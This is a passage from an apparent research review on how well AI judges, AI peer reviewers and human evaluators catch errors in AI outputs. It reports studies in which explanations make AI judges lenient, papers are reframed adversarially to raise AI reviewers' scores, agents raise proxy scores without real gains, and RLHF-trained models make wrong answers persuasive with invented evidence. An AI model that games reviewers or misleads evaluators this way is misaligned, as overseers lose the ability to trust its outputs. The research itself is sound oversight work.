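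Long, open-ended answers have been harder to improve. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems from law, the humanities, maths and other fields, and marked each answer against a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. Over five turns of self-review, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When told which checklist items it had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. This suggests that models have more trouble finding faults than fixing them. However, the feedback was based on the same checklist as the final mark, so the models were partly learning what the marker would look for. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may find more of their own faults.

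### One producer and three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, used one model to produce answers and changed only the reviewer. The producer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote one solution to each of 100 olympiad maths problems. Three reviewers then examined the same solutions without seeing the answer key: Gemini itself, a mid-tier model from another family (gpt-oss-20b) and a weak model (Llama-3.1-8B) that could solve almost none of the problems. Each reviewer accepted or rejected every solution and gave reasons. After a rejection, the producer made one final revision.

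| Reviewer | Final accuracy | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | – | – | – |
| Same model | 58% | 85% | 35% | 59 |
| Other family, mid-tier | 64% | 56% | 2% | 28 |
| Weak model | 52% | 4% | 0% | 2 |

Only the mid-tier reviewer's gain of 12 points was statistically significant. Self-review's gain of 6 points could be due to chance (p = 0.146), and so could the difference between the two gains (p = 0.238). Self-review caught far more errors, but it also rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers, while the mid-tier reviewer rejected only one. By the standard formulas, discriminability was about 1.5 for self-review and about 2.2 for the mid-tier reviewer, although the second figure depends on that single false rejection.

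Tanveer then followed every rejection to its outcome.

| Outcome of the rejection | Same model | Other family | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Right answer damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer replaced by another wrong one | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer left unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answer left unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |

Self-review looks fairly safe here, with three damaged answers in 100, but that is because the producer kept its answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections. In the other three cases, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In one of these, the reviewer rejected a correct answer of 17 with an irrelevant geometrical argument, and the producer changed it to 7. If all 18 mistaken rejections had led to wrong answers, accuracy would have dropped to 43%.

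A first-round approval from self-review was better evidence that an answer was right than one from the mid-tier reviewer, even though self-review's rejections did less to improve the final answers. Self-review was harsher, approving 41 answers, of which 34 (83%) were right. The mid-tier reviewer approved 72, of which 51 (71%) were right. The weak model approved 98, of which 52 (53%) were right.

Some of the weak model's approvals were fluent. In one, it endorsed an answer of 6 to a problem whose answer is 133, restated the solution step by step, and described an area as "correctly calculated". Tanveer picked this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such reviews were. A reader without the time to redo the problem could easily take that review for a real check, but the experiment didn't test this with readers. The weak reviewer roughly doubled the computation and changed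 no final answers.

The study is a small pilot, as Tanveer acknowledges. It uses one producer, one round of revision and only problems with numerical answers. A limit on the free service cut off many of the mid-tier model's reviews, so Tanveer gave all three reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which meant they could miss earlier mistakes. Even then, 16% of the mid-tier reviews were unusable and were counted as approvals, which lowers that reviewer's catch rate and makes its approvals look less informative. The change also affected the weak model, which had mostly returned empty text with the longer input.

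The design also can't separate the effect of a reviewer's ability from that of its model family, because all three reviewers came from different families. No condition had the producer try again without a critique. Its answers varied from run to run, so a second attempt might have fixed some of the flawed ones anyway.

### Critiques that change nothing and changes that fix nothing

The producer's tendency to ignore critiques protected it from a bad reviewer in Tanveer's pilot, but it can also prevent a producer from benefiting from a good one. *Precise but Uncoupled* compares two ways of organising copies of the same model on 4,181 olympiad problems. In the pipeline, one copy plans, one solves and one reviews. In the open discussion, three copies work on a shared answer and must all approve it before submission. Both setups could try again after a failed submission.

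The pipeline reviewer's warnings pointed to a real error 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% in the discussion. Yet the discussion solved 89.2% of the problems, while the pipeline solved 85.2%. Correct and useful critiques changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 93.5% in the discussion. They led to a repair 5.1% of the time in the pipeline and 28.6% in the discussion.

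One attempted remedy, requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique, reduced the share of useful critiques that changed the answer to 17.5% and final accuracy to 82.5%. The solver could acknowledge a critique without changing its answer. Putting the critique directly into the solver's working text worked better, with a final accuracy of 86.3%.

Still, a producer that accepts every critique would be worse off with a poor reviewer. When the reviewer wrongly attacked a correct answer, the pipeline kept the answer 92% of the time, while the discussion kept it 71% of the time. The two designs also differ in their approval rules and in what each copy can see, and the discussion used about 50% more text. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences raised accuracy. A smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 found the same gap in how often useful critiques changed the answer, but not the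 same overall ranking.

When a model changes its answer after review, the new answer is often wrong too. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested five models on maths and science questions, using both self-review and debates among three copies of the same model. The study counted any change of answer as a detection. Depending on the model, task and method, 53% to 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

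The harm is smaller than that range suggests, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. In debates on competition maths, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes ended in a wrong answer, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%, probably in part because the three copies' answers went to a vote. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that more rounds can't raise expected accuracy while most changes end in a wrong answer. This doesn't follow, because accuracy rises if changes correct more answers than they spoil, as in the break-even rule.

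The paper's figures on how often review damages correct answers are also hard to reconcile. It reports that under 2% of all changes were away from a correct answer. Yet when GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed about 22% of them, and about a third of those changes produced a correct answer. Those corrections alone should have raised accuracy by about 7 points, but it fell by 2. About 9 points must have been lost because review damaged correct answers or because the marking program couldn't read some answers.

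Changing one wrong answer to another may affect trust more than accuracy. In Tanveer's pilot, 23 answers were correctly rejected in self-review and then changed, but were still wrong. Someone who sees the record of the review could take these cases for successes.

### Feedback from outside the model

Outside evidence helps even when it only shows whether an answer is right. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key, the model never changed a correct answer, so the damage rate was zero and further attempts could only help. Some real tasks have a partial substitute for the key, such as a set of tests for a program or the issuer's register for a certificate. These substitutes can also supply facts missing from the draft.

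More detailed feedback can show the producer where its errors are. Xu and colleagues repeated their translation experiment with a separate program that compared each draft with a human translation and marked the place, type and severity of every error, but didn't supply the correct wording. With this feedback, GPT-4 got the sentence about the mice nearly right in two revisions, raising its human score from −11 to −1.

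People can also provide the outside evidence. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model drafted long captions for videos. Experts compared each draft with the video and wrote down what was wrong or missing. The model then rewrote the caption, and the experts revised their critique until the caption was accurate. In a user study, this produced more accurate captions than having people edit the text by hand. The experts had training, incentives and a detailed guide to what a caption should contain, so the result is weak evidence about how a hurried reviewer without these would do.

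The clearest recent example of successful revision comes from Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They asked 19 models for texts that met exact requirements, such as a set number of words or certain words in certain positions. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, counting first drafts that already passed. On the word-count tasks, several models were still improving in the later rounds. By contrast, *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that a model revising its own answers without outside feedback gained little after the first pass.

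Even with perfect feedback, the 19 models had an average success rate of 55.5%, and the lowest rate was 17.4%. Differences in the first drafts don't explain the spread. Starting from the same drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 85.4% of word-count cases and GLM-4 9B itself in 8.3%. When models failed, they often returned an earlier draft word for word. *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, similarly found that feedback from a much larger model helped a model with 3 billion parameters but not one with 1 billion.

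The requirements in Jiang and colleagues' experiment concern form, and a program can check them completely, but a text with exactly the right number of words can still be false. Tests of content usually miss some flaws, and repeated revision can produce answers that pass despite them, as repeated attempts did in the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues. In a study included in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues measured how often this happened when AI agents repeatedly rewrote code to improve its performance. In 73.8% of the runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the score that guided the revisions went up while performance on the real task did not.

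## Experiments on AI judges and AI peer reviewers

In most revision experiments, the answer itself changes between scorings, so a higher score may reflect a real improvement. Two teams avoided this problem in 2026 by changing the text but not the substance. One used short answers to questions about images, and the other used whole scientific papers.

### An explanation beside the answer

Cai and colleagues built JUPE, a test of questions about charts, medical scans and pictures that tend to mislead models. GPT-5.4 mini supplied answers to the 180 questions in the main set, 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen AI judges from five model families rated each answer on a four-step scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They saw the answer either alone or with 80 to 100 words of support. This support was a plain explanation written afterwards to justify the answer, the chain of thought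 the model produced on its way to the answer, or a persuasive rewrite of that chain of thought using one of 41 techniques, which ranged from compliments to threats.

| Text shown with the answer | Mean catch rate | Mean false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive version | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
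| Explanation of another item | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Plain explanations cut the judges' catch rate, the share of wrong answers they rejected, by 12.7 percentage points, and chains of thought cut it by 13.8. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3%, because the judges also rejected fewer correct answers. For one judge, Gemma 3-27B, accuracy rose while the catch rate fell by 8 to 10 points.

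In signal-detection terms, the judges' threshold for acceptance fell by 0.39 with plain explanations and 0.45 with chains of thought, while their ability to tell right from wrong did not clearly change. The estimate of that ability, measured by d′, is imprecise. With plain explanations, the average change was +0.04, but the data are compatible with anything from −0.16 to +0.26.

Even without explanations, approval from these judges was weak evidence of correctness. The average judge accepted 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1.33 (76.7/57.6). With plain explanations, the multiplier is 1.24. If 70% of answers are correct at the start, an approved answer has about a 76% chance of being correct without explanations and 74% with plain explanations.

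A judge accepted between 36% and 39% of even the wrong answers it called "definitely incorrect" when it saw them alone, once they came with a supporting explanation. Deliberate persuasion had no additional effect on average. Threats lowered the catch rate by about 15 points and densely informative text lowered it by about 14, and a technique's effect was unrelated to how much rhetoric it used. A filter for manipulative language would therefore miss most of the problem.

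### What the judges responded to

The empty text referred to careful examination and key visual elements without mentioning anything in the picture. It made the judges very slightly stricter, so the mere presence of an explanation can't account for the leniency. The explanation of another item, a real chain of thought about a different question from the same field, made all fourteen judges stricter. They rejected more than half of the correct answers, even though irrelevant reasoning doesn't make a correct answer wrong. The judges evidently read the explanations and gave them weight that should have gone to the image.

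Accurate but irrelevant evidence also made judges miss more wrong answers. On a separate set of everyday scenes, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around whatever object the answer named, so a wrong answer came with a correctly placed box around the wrong object. Twelve judges caught 73.0% of wrong answers when the answers had no support, 57.5% when they came with a plain explanation, and 50.3% when they came with both the explanation and the box. The brochure in the supplier report is similar because its link works but it proves nothing about the certificate.

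Two of the fourteen judges didn't become more lenient on the main set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly stricter whenever any text accompanied the answer, including the empty text, so the content of an explanation hardly affected it. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 38.5% of wrong answers with a plain explanation and 28.1% without one, and its discriminability rose by 0.50. Part of that rise in discriminability may have little to do with the explanations, since the empty text produced a rise of 0.29. But a plain explanation lowered Luna's catch rate by about 4 points on the everyday scenes.

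Catch rates fell by about 20 points for the eight open-source judges, which had between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial ones. Cai and colleagues ran every commercial judge at the lowest reasoning setting its provider offers, so the effect may be smaller in careful use. However, extra reasoning doesn't reliably remove it. When six open-source judges had to think step by step before giving a verdict on the same scale, a plain explanation still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points out of 100, compared with 14.1 without the reasoning step. The increase was largest, at 20 to 23 points, when the answer and explanation came as one continuous response, which is how most people receive an AI's answer.

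Question difficulty only partly explains why persuasive explanations mislead AI judges. Cai and colleagues gave judges deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions, then added persuasive explanations. The judges could answer 93% of the questions themselves, but adding the explanations lowered their catch rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, and its catch rate still fell by about 6 percentage points.

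Changing the instructions helped some judges and not others. On average, ten judges caught 40.2% of wrong answers when there was no explanation and 24.4% when a persuasive explanation was present. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the second figure to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might bias them had almost no effect. Working out an answer first is of limited help to these judges because they get only about half of the questions right on their own.

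The instruction to be cautious raised Gemma 3-12B's catch rate from 25.8% to 48.5%, slightly above its rate when shown no explanation. But it also raised the false rejection rate from 9.8% to 24.8%. Discriminability (d′) was about 0.64 both before and after the instruction, so the instruction made the judge stricter again but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The same instruction lowered InternVL3.5-8B's catch rate by one percentage point.

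### Rewritten papers with the same results

The framing of a scientific paper can make its results more persuasive, as an explanation can for an answer. AI reviewers now read real submissions. AAAI, a large AI conference, has tried AI-written reviews in its review process. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reviewers would score a paper higher if only its presentation changed. They collected over 500 unpublished papers on machine learning, vision and language, most of them neither clearly bad nor clearly good. An automated system then used the AI reviewer's comments to revise the abstract, introduction, discussion and similar passages for up to eight rounds. It could reword the description of the methods without altering the facts in it, but had to leave the data, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results untouched.

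The reviewers followed the official guidelines of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and scored papers from 1 to 10, with 6 just above the acceptance threshold.

| Reviewer | Score before | Score after | Papers gaining at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

Averaged over the three reviewers, scores rose by 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Random variation explains little of this increase. Scores from repeated reviews of an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.28, depending on the reviewer. Keeping the highest-scoring of eight versions would raise scores even if the revisions did nothing, but with three reviews per version, it would add roughly 0.2 points at most.

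A producer can get part of this gain without trying to game the reviewer. On a subset of the papers, Yang and colleagues ran a second system that also revised in response to reviews for eight rounds, but without an adversarial aim. It raised Sonnet 4's scores by 0.90 points, compared with 1.53 for the adversarial system, and Sonnet 4.5's by 0.55, compared with 1.02. So what looks like diligent revision accounted for more than half of the effect. A single rewrite raised scores by only 0.25 to 0.33 points.

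Sentence-level polishing did not drive the increase. Rounds that included it produced a new best version 27.8% of the time, slightly below the average for all rounds. Rounds that changed the paper's positioning relative to earlier research did so 49.3% of the time. Each round mixed several kinds of edit, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of each kind.

Some of the higher scores may be deserved, since clearer writing improves a paper. The substance may also have changed more than the design intended. Three people compared 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was the original, and rated how closely the scientific content matched. Only 20 pairs met the threshold that Yang and colleagues had set for "preserved". On a scale from 0 to 2, the experimental set-up scored 1.93 and the main claims 0.97. Yang and colleagues read this as support for their design, because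 the methods and set-up stayed much the same. But reviewers are supposed to notice when a paper makes different claims from the same data, and if the new claims were larger, a careful reviewer should have marked the paper down. The experiment shows that AI reviewers reward reframing, but it is weaker evidence that they do so when the meaning stays the same.

### Weaknesses that go away without a repair

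Yang and colleagues examined in detail how one paper's score rose from 3 to 6. The paper proposed a way to measure how well a simplified picture of complex data preserves the original, and tried it on two datasets. The AI reviewer, Sonnet 4.5, listed six weaknesses. After the revision, its review omitted three of them and described the other three more gently.

One reviewer complained that two datasets were too few for a top conference. The revised paper still had two, but described them as "complementary data regimes". The reviewer then repeated that phrase among the paper's strengths and reduced the complaint to a milder remark about narrow scope. The reviewer had also objected that the paper lacked a comparison with similar measures. The revision added a paragraph on why one such comparison would be impractical, and the reviewer mentioned this discussion and criticized the missing comparison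 less severely. In a third case, the complaint was that the theory was "not rigorously established". The revision presented a known result as a proposition with a proof, and the reviewer then asked only for deeper analysis.

Yang and colleagues say the common thread is that the reviewer mistook the appearance of addressing a problem for a solution. An explanation of why an experiment is missing can be good, but the reviewer could not tell whether the authors had reasoned that way at the time or came up with the reason after the complaint. Their reading seems too harsh for at least one of the six weaknesses. The reviewer had complained that the paper contained no analysis of computing costs, and the revision added one, which repaired the weakness if the analysis was sound. The example is also a single paper, picked because it illustrates the point.

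Across the wider data, it was easier to gain praise than to reduce criticism. A separate AI judge compared the reviews before and after each round and found that praise had grown in 86.1% of rounds, while criticism had become milder in 68.4% and harsher in the rest. In 15.8% of the rounds where the overall score rose, the stated weaknesses had become more severe, so someone who read only the score could come away with the opposite impression from someone who read the critique. The reviewers did hold on to some objections. Scores for papers with concrete gaps, such as a test on a single dataset, tended to level off between 5.0 and 5.5 however many rounds followed.

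### Judges and their own work

Self-preference is the tendency of an AI judge to rate its own output above work that is as good or better. It matters for review because developers often use the same model to produce work and to review it. A model may give its own work a high score because the work is good, so a test for self-preference needs an outside measure of quality.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has such a measure in the standards it applies to its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks the group does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the next round, none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of employees.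 Comparing a model's ratings of its own and other people's work with marks like these can show whether it favours its own. However, the tasks and the standard both come from a single organisation.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and could increase it.

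JUPE was designed for another purpose, but its results suggest that a model can favor its own answers without recognizing them. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers in the main set, and as a judge it caught only 17.7% of the wrong ones when it saw them alone, the lowest rate of the fourteen judges. In a smaller test, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers, and GPT-5.4 mini caught 28.0% of the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Flash also caught fewer of its own errors (31.2%) than of GPT-5.4 mini's (40.6%). Both models were also less likely to reject correct answers they had written themselves. Nobody told the judges which model had written each answer. A model that misreads a chart when answering will probably misread it the same way when judging, so its own mistake will look right. The smaller test had only about 50 wrong answers, so differences of ten points could be chance.

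In Tanveer's pilot with olympiad problems, self-review was harsher than review by either of the other models, on both right and wrong answers. The instruction to find faults may outweigh any bias toward familiar reasoning, at least in mathematics.

### Weak spots that models share

Yang and colleagues tested whether reviewers make related mistakes by giving revised papers to reviewers that weren't involved in the revision. If the mistakes were unrelated, a paper revised to please one reviewer would not score higher with another. The table shows the average gain in score on a subset of the papers.

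| Feedback during revision came from | Scored by Sonnet 4 | Scored by Sonnet 4.5 | Scored by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

Every new reviewer gave the revision a higher score than it had given the original. The average gain was 1.42 points when the same model guided the revision and scored the result, and 0.88 when a different model scored it. Yang and colleagues link the difference to self-preference, but a simpler explanation is that the revisions answered the first reviewer's particular complaints.

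The size of the gain depended heavily on the choice of second reviewer. It averaged 1.50 points between the two Claude models and 0.57 between a Claude model and GPT-5-mini, and there was almost none when Sonnet 4.5 scored papers revised for GPT-5-mini. An organisation that wants a second opinion would do better to get it from another developer's model, although some of the undeserved gain will probably carry over even then. Part of what carries over may also reflect real clarity, which two good reviewers should both reward.

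In Cai and colleagues' experiment, explanations made twelve of the fourteen AI judges more willing to accept answers, and it mattered little whether GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3 Flash had written the explanation. The judges whose performance dropped most with one writer tended to drop most with the other (a correlation of 0.90). Different persuasive techniques worked best on different judges. A panel vote might therefore cancel the effect of a particular argument, but it would not remove the general leniency, because nearly all the judges share it.

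### A model that corrected the experts

A model can also catch what specialists have missed. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts in theoretical physics for 50 unpublished research problems with known solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which had no hints but could search the web and run calculations, gave the right final answer to 49. Some correct answers did not match the experts' solutions at first because the experts had made subtle errors. An automated analysis of the answers also found two problems whose wording left a convention unspecified, which their writers and editors had overlooked.

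The conditions were very different from those in JUPE. The model worked out its own answer without having to judge whether an expert's solution was convincing, and disagreements gave people a reason to check again. Chandra and colleagues considered using an AI judge to compare formulas but decided it would add a source of error, so they asked for numerical results, which leave less room for a generous reading. The model could also solve nearly every problem, whereas the JUPE judges who gained little from solving first were right about half the time. Independent solving appears to need both a capable solver and a comparison that doesn't depend on the solver's impression of someone else's reasoning.

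The experts and the model weren't fully independent, because some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems. And a research plan or a supplier report has no final number to compare.

Errors in the experts' solutions matter for the other experiments too, because every catch rate depends on an answer key. When people checked a sample of 59 JUPE questions, a majority judged the key correct for 93% of the questions. A few of the judges' apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the key. But the judges were scored against the same key with and without explanations, so its errors can't explain why the judges became more lenient.

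### From an AI judge's score to a human reader

Neither JUPE nor the study of rewritten papers measured whether people accept more wrong claims. Four people rated the coherence of JUPE's explanations, giving the supportive ones about 4.5 out of 5 and the empty and mismatched ones 1.9. The raters did not report whether a coherent explanation made a wrong answer more believable. No human referee scored the rewritten papers.

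AI reviewers agree with humans to some extent on ordinary papers. Across 64 papers from past ICLR conferences, their scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with the average human score. That agreement may not hold when papers are revised to raise the AI reviewer's score. In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, the AI judge's scores stayed high in the last round while the human scores fell. An experienced human referee might count the datasets and ignore what the paper calls them, while a tired one might be persuaded as easily as the model was. We therefore can't use a 1.21-point gain from an AI reviewer to predict how much either referee's score would rise.

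When explanations sway an AI judge, people can end up trusting wrong answers more, even if the explanations would never have fooled them. Developers use AI judges to measure how good a model is, and readers see only the result. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and JUPE's average judge marks its answers. The model would score 69% with bare answers and 81% if it gave the same answers with plain explanations. A buyer comparing the two scores would think the version with explanations was better.

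## Experiments with people who evaluate AI outputs

The AI judges in JUPE worked only from a picture, an answer and any text that came with the answer. People who review AI outputs can often check further, for example by opening a source or running a program, though they may not have time. In the experiments below, the researchers already had an answer key or a list of known faults. Some varied how they trained the producer, and others varied the help they gave the reviewer.

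### Answers trained to win approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong outputs harder for people to catch. This is an early result on small models with 7 billion parameters. They used Llama 2 for questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They trained Llama 2 in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's ratings of similar answers, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two replies. They rewarded DeepSeek-Coder for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward stood in for evaluators' approval, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

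Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage, which ran to several thousand words, but had only three minutes to decide. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests with a tool. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

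| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while the share of correct outputs barely changed, as Goodhart's law would predict. After training on ratings of similar answers, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the outputs, a higher error rate than random guessing would produce.

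Reduced effort doesn't explain the higher error rate. On the reading questions, evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after the training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after it (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, so a few easily misled people didn't cause the increase in the averages. The programming result is the least certain of the three because only ten people took part (p = 0.049).

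Before the training, Llama 2 also invented evidence, but evaluators often found it irrelevant, and some arguments switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After the training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence supported the answer. In one case, Llama 2 backed a wrong answer about free-to-read academic journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

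After the training, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on tests, and wrong programs could pass all three to five tests they wrote. In one case, the program written before the training passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear layout let evaluators find the error. The program written after the training passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the evaluators wrote. The later programs were also less likely to contain the out-of-range errors that evaluators tend to look for first.

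For comparison, Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for true correctness. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false acceptance rate increased much less than in the main experiment. On the reading questions, this reward did not encourage good explanations, so the explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. This suggests that the choice of reward, rather than training itself, made the wrong answers persuasive in the main experiment.

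### What the trained model could not see

The reading results depend on a flaw in the training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code and found that the reward models were not given the passage. They scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could reward what sounded right but could not check it. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. When they repeated the original experiment, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

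They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages for both models and a newer producer (Llama 3.1) that had room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer producer but the old, shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests the missing text was the main obstacle to learning. Even with the shortened passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern may also have depended on the older model or on the lack of room to reason.

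Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids and that the published paper doesn't mention the restriction. The criticism applies less to programming, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, though a tight limit on program length may still have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming part or have people evaluate the answers from their corrected reading model, which could be right far more often and still make errors that are hard to catch.

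The criticism doesn't undermine the findings about human evaluators. The evaluators had the full passage, didn't know which model they were judging, and accepted many more wrong answers after the model's training. But the experiment no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It better supports the narrower claim that a producer learns to make its errors convincing when it can't find out the truth and its reward comes from a reviewer who can't either. The two models that worked on the supplier report were in much the same position, since neither opened the register.

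Less direct evidence from stronger models suggests that human approval can favour agreement and flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that the people whose choices Anthropic used for training tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that such incentives are real and have affected commercial systems, but attribute those cases to training on feedback from users, whose preferences may differ from those of paid raters. A flattering reply also isn't necessarily a wrong answer that passed a check, so these cases don't show how much false acceptance rises.

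### AI critics for human reviewers

One remedy for missed errors is to give people an AI that looks for faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code, describe each bug, and check that an existing AI critic missed it at least once in three tries. The same contractors then compared critiques of the code they had altered, so they knew what a good critique should mention.

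CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and secondarily because they didn't know particular code libraries well enough. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the AI critique to the human one in 63% of cases.

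The critics also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Critiques that caught more real bugs also tended to include more false ones, because a longer list of problems is more likely to contain both. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of the critiques, but they didn't know which balance between the two would serve human reviewers best.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments instead of writing critiques from scratch. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Their critiques covered serious problems about as well as CriticGPT's did, and much better than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. The contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments therefore helped mainly by removing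 some of its false alarms. An invented bug can lead a reviewer to reject a working program, but the experiment measured the quality of critiques rather than final verdicts, so it doesn't give a false rejection rate.

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who worked without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

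The gap between 24% and 6% probably overstates what the critic contributed. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which are more likely to be bad. These tasks also had no answer key, so some reviewers may have accepted faults the critic invented. The critiques clearly changed people's minds, and the results on inserted bugs make it likely that many of those changes were right, but we can't tell how many from the 24% alone.

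### Arguments for one answer or for both

An AI can also help a reviewer by arguing. In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. In consultancy, a single AI defends one answer, and the researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Khan and colleagues that judges agree more with a stronger consultant and become less accurate as a result.

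Ordinary consultancy is an odd model of everyday review, because people who follow the AI are right only half the time. A reviewer at work usually believes, with good reason, that the AI is mostly right. To reproduce that belief, Recchia and colleagues told the 192 participants in their first study that the model was right most of the time but not always. Each participant answered four questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. Participants recorded a first guess, chatted freely with GPT-3.5, then gave a final answer. Before the chat, half of them read one AI-written argument for each possible answer.

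Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better by accepting its answers than they did by questioning it. Those who saw both arguments scored 73% and those who didn't scored 69%, but the improvement over the first guess did not differ reliably between the groups.

Participants who had read the two arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Across the whole study, participants were right in 38% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong (72 of 192) and in about 82% of the cases where it was right. Not all of those 72 correct answers came from good checking. In 40 of them, the participant drew out a contradiction or worked out the answer from pieces of information, but in 20 the model switched to arguing for the correct answer during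 the chat.

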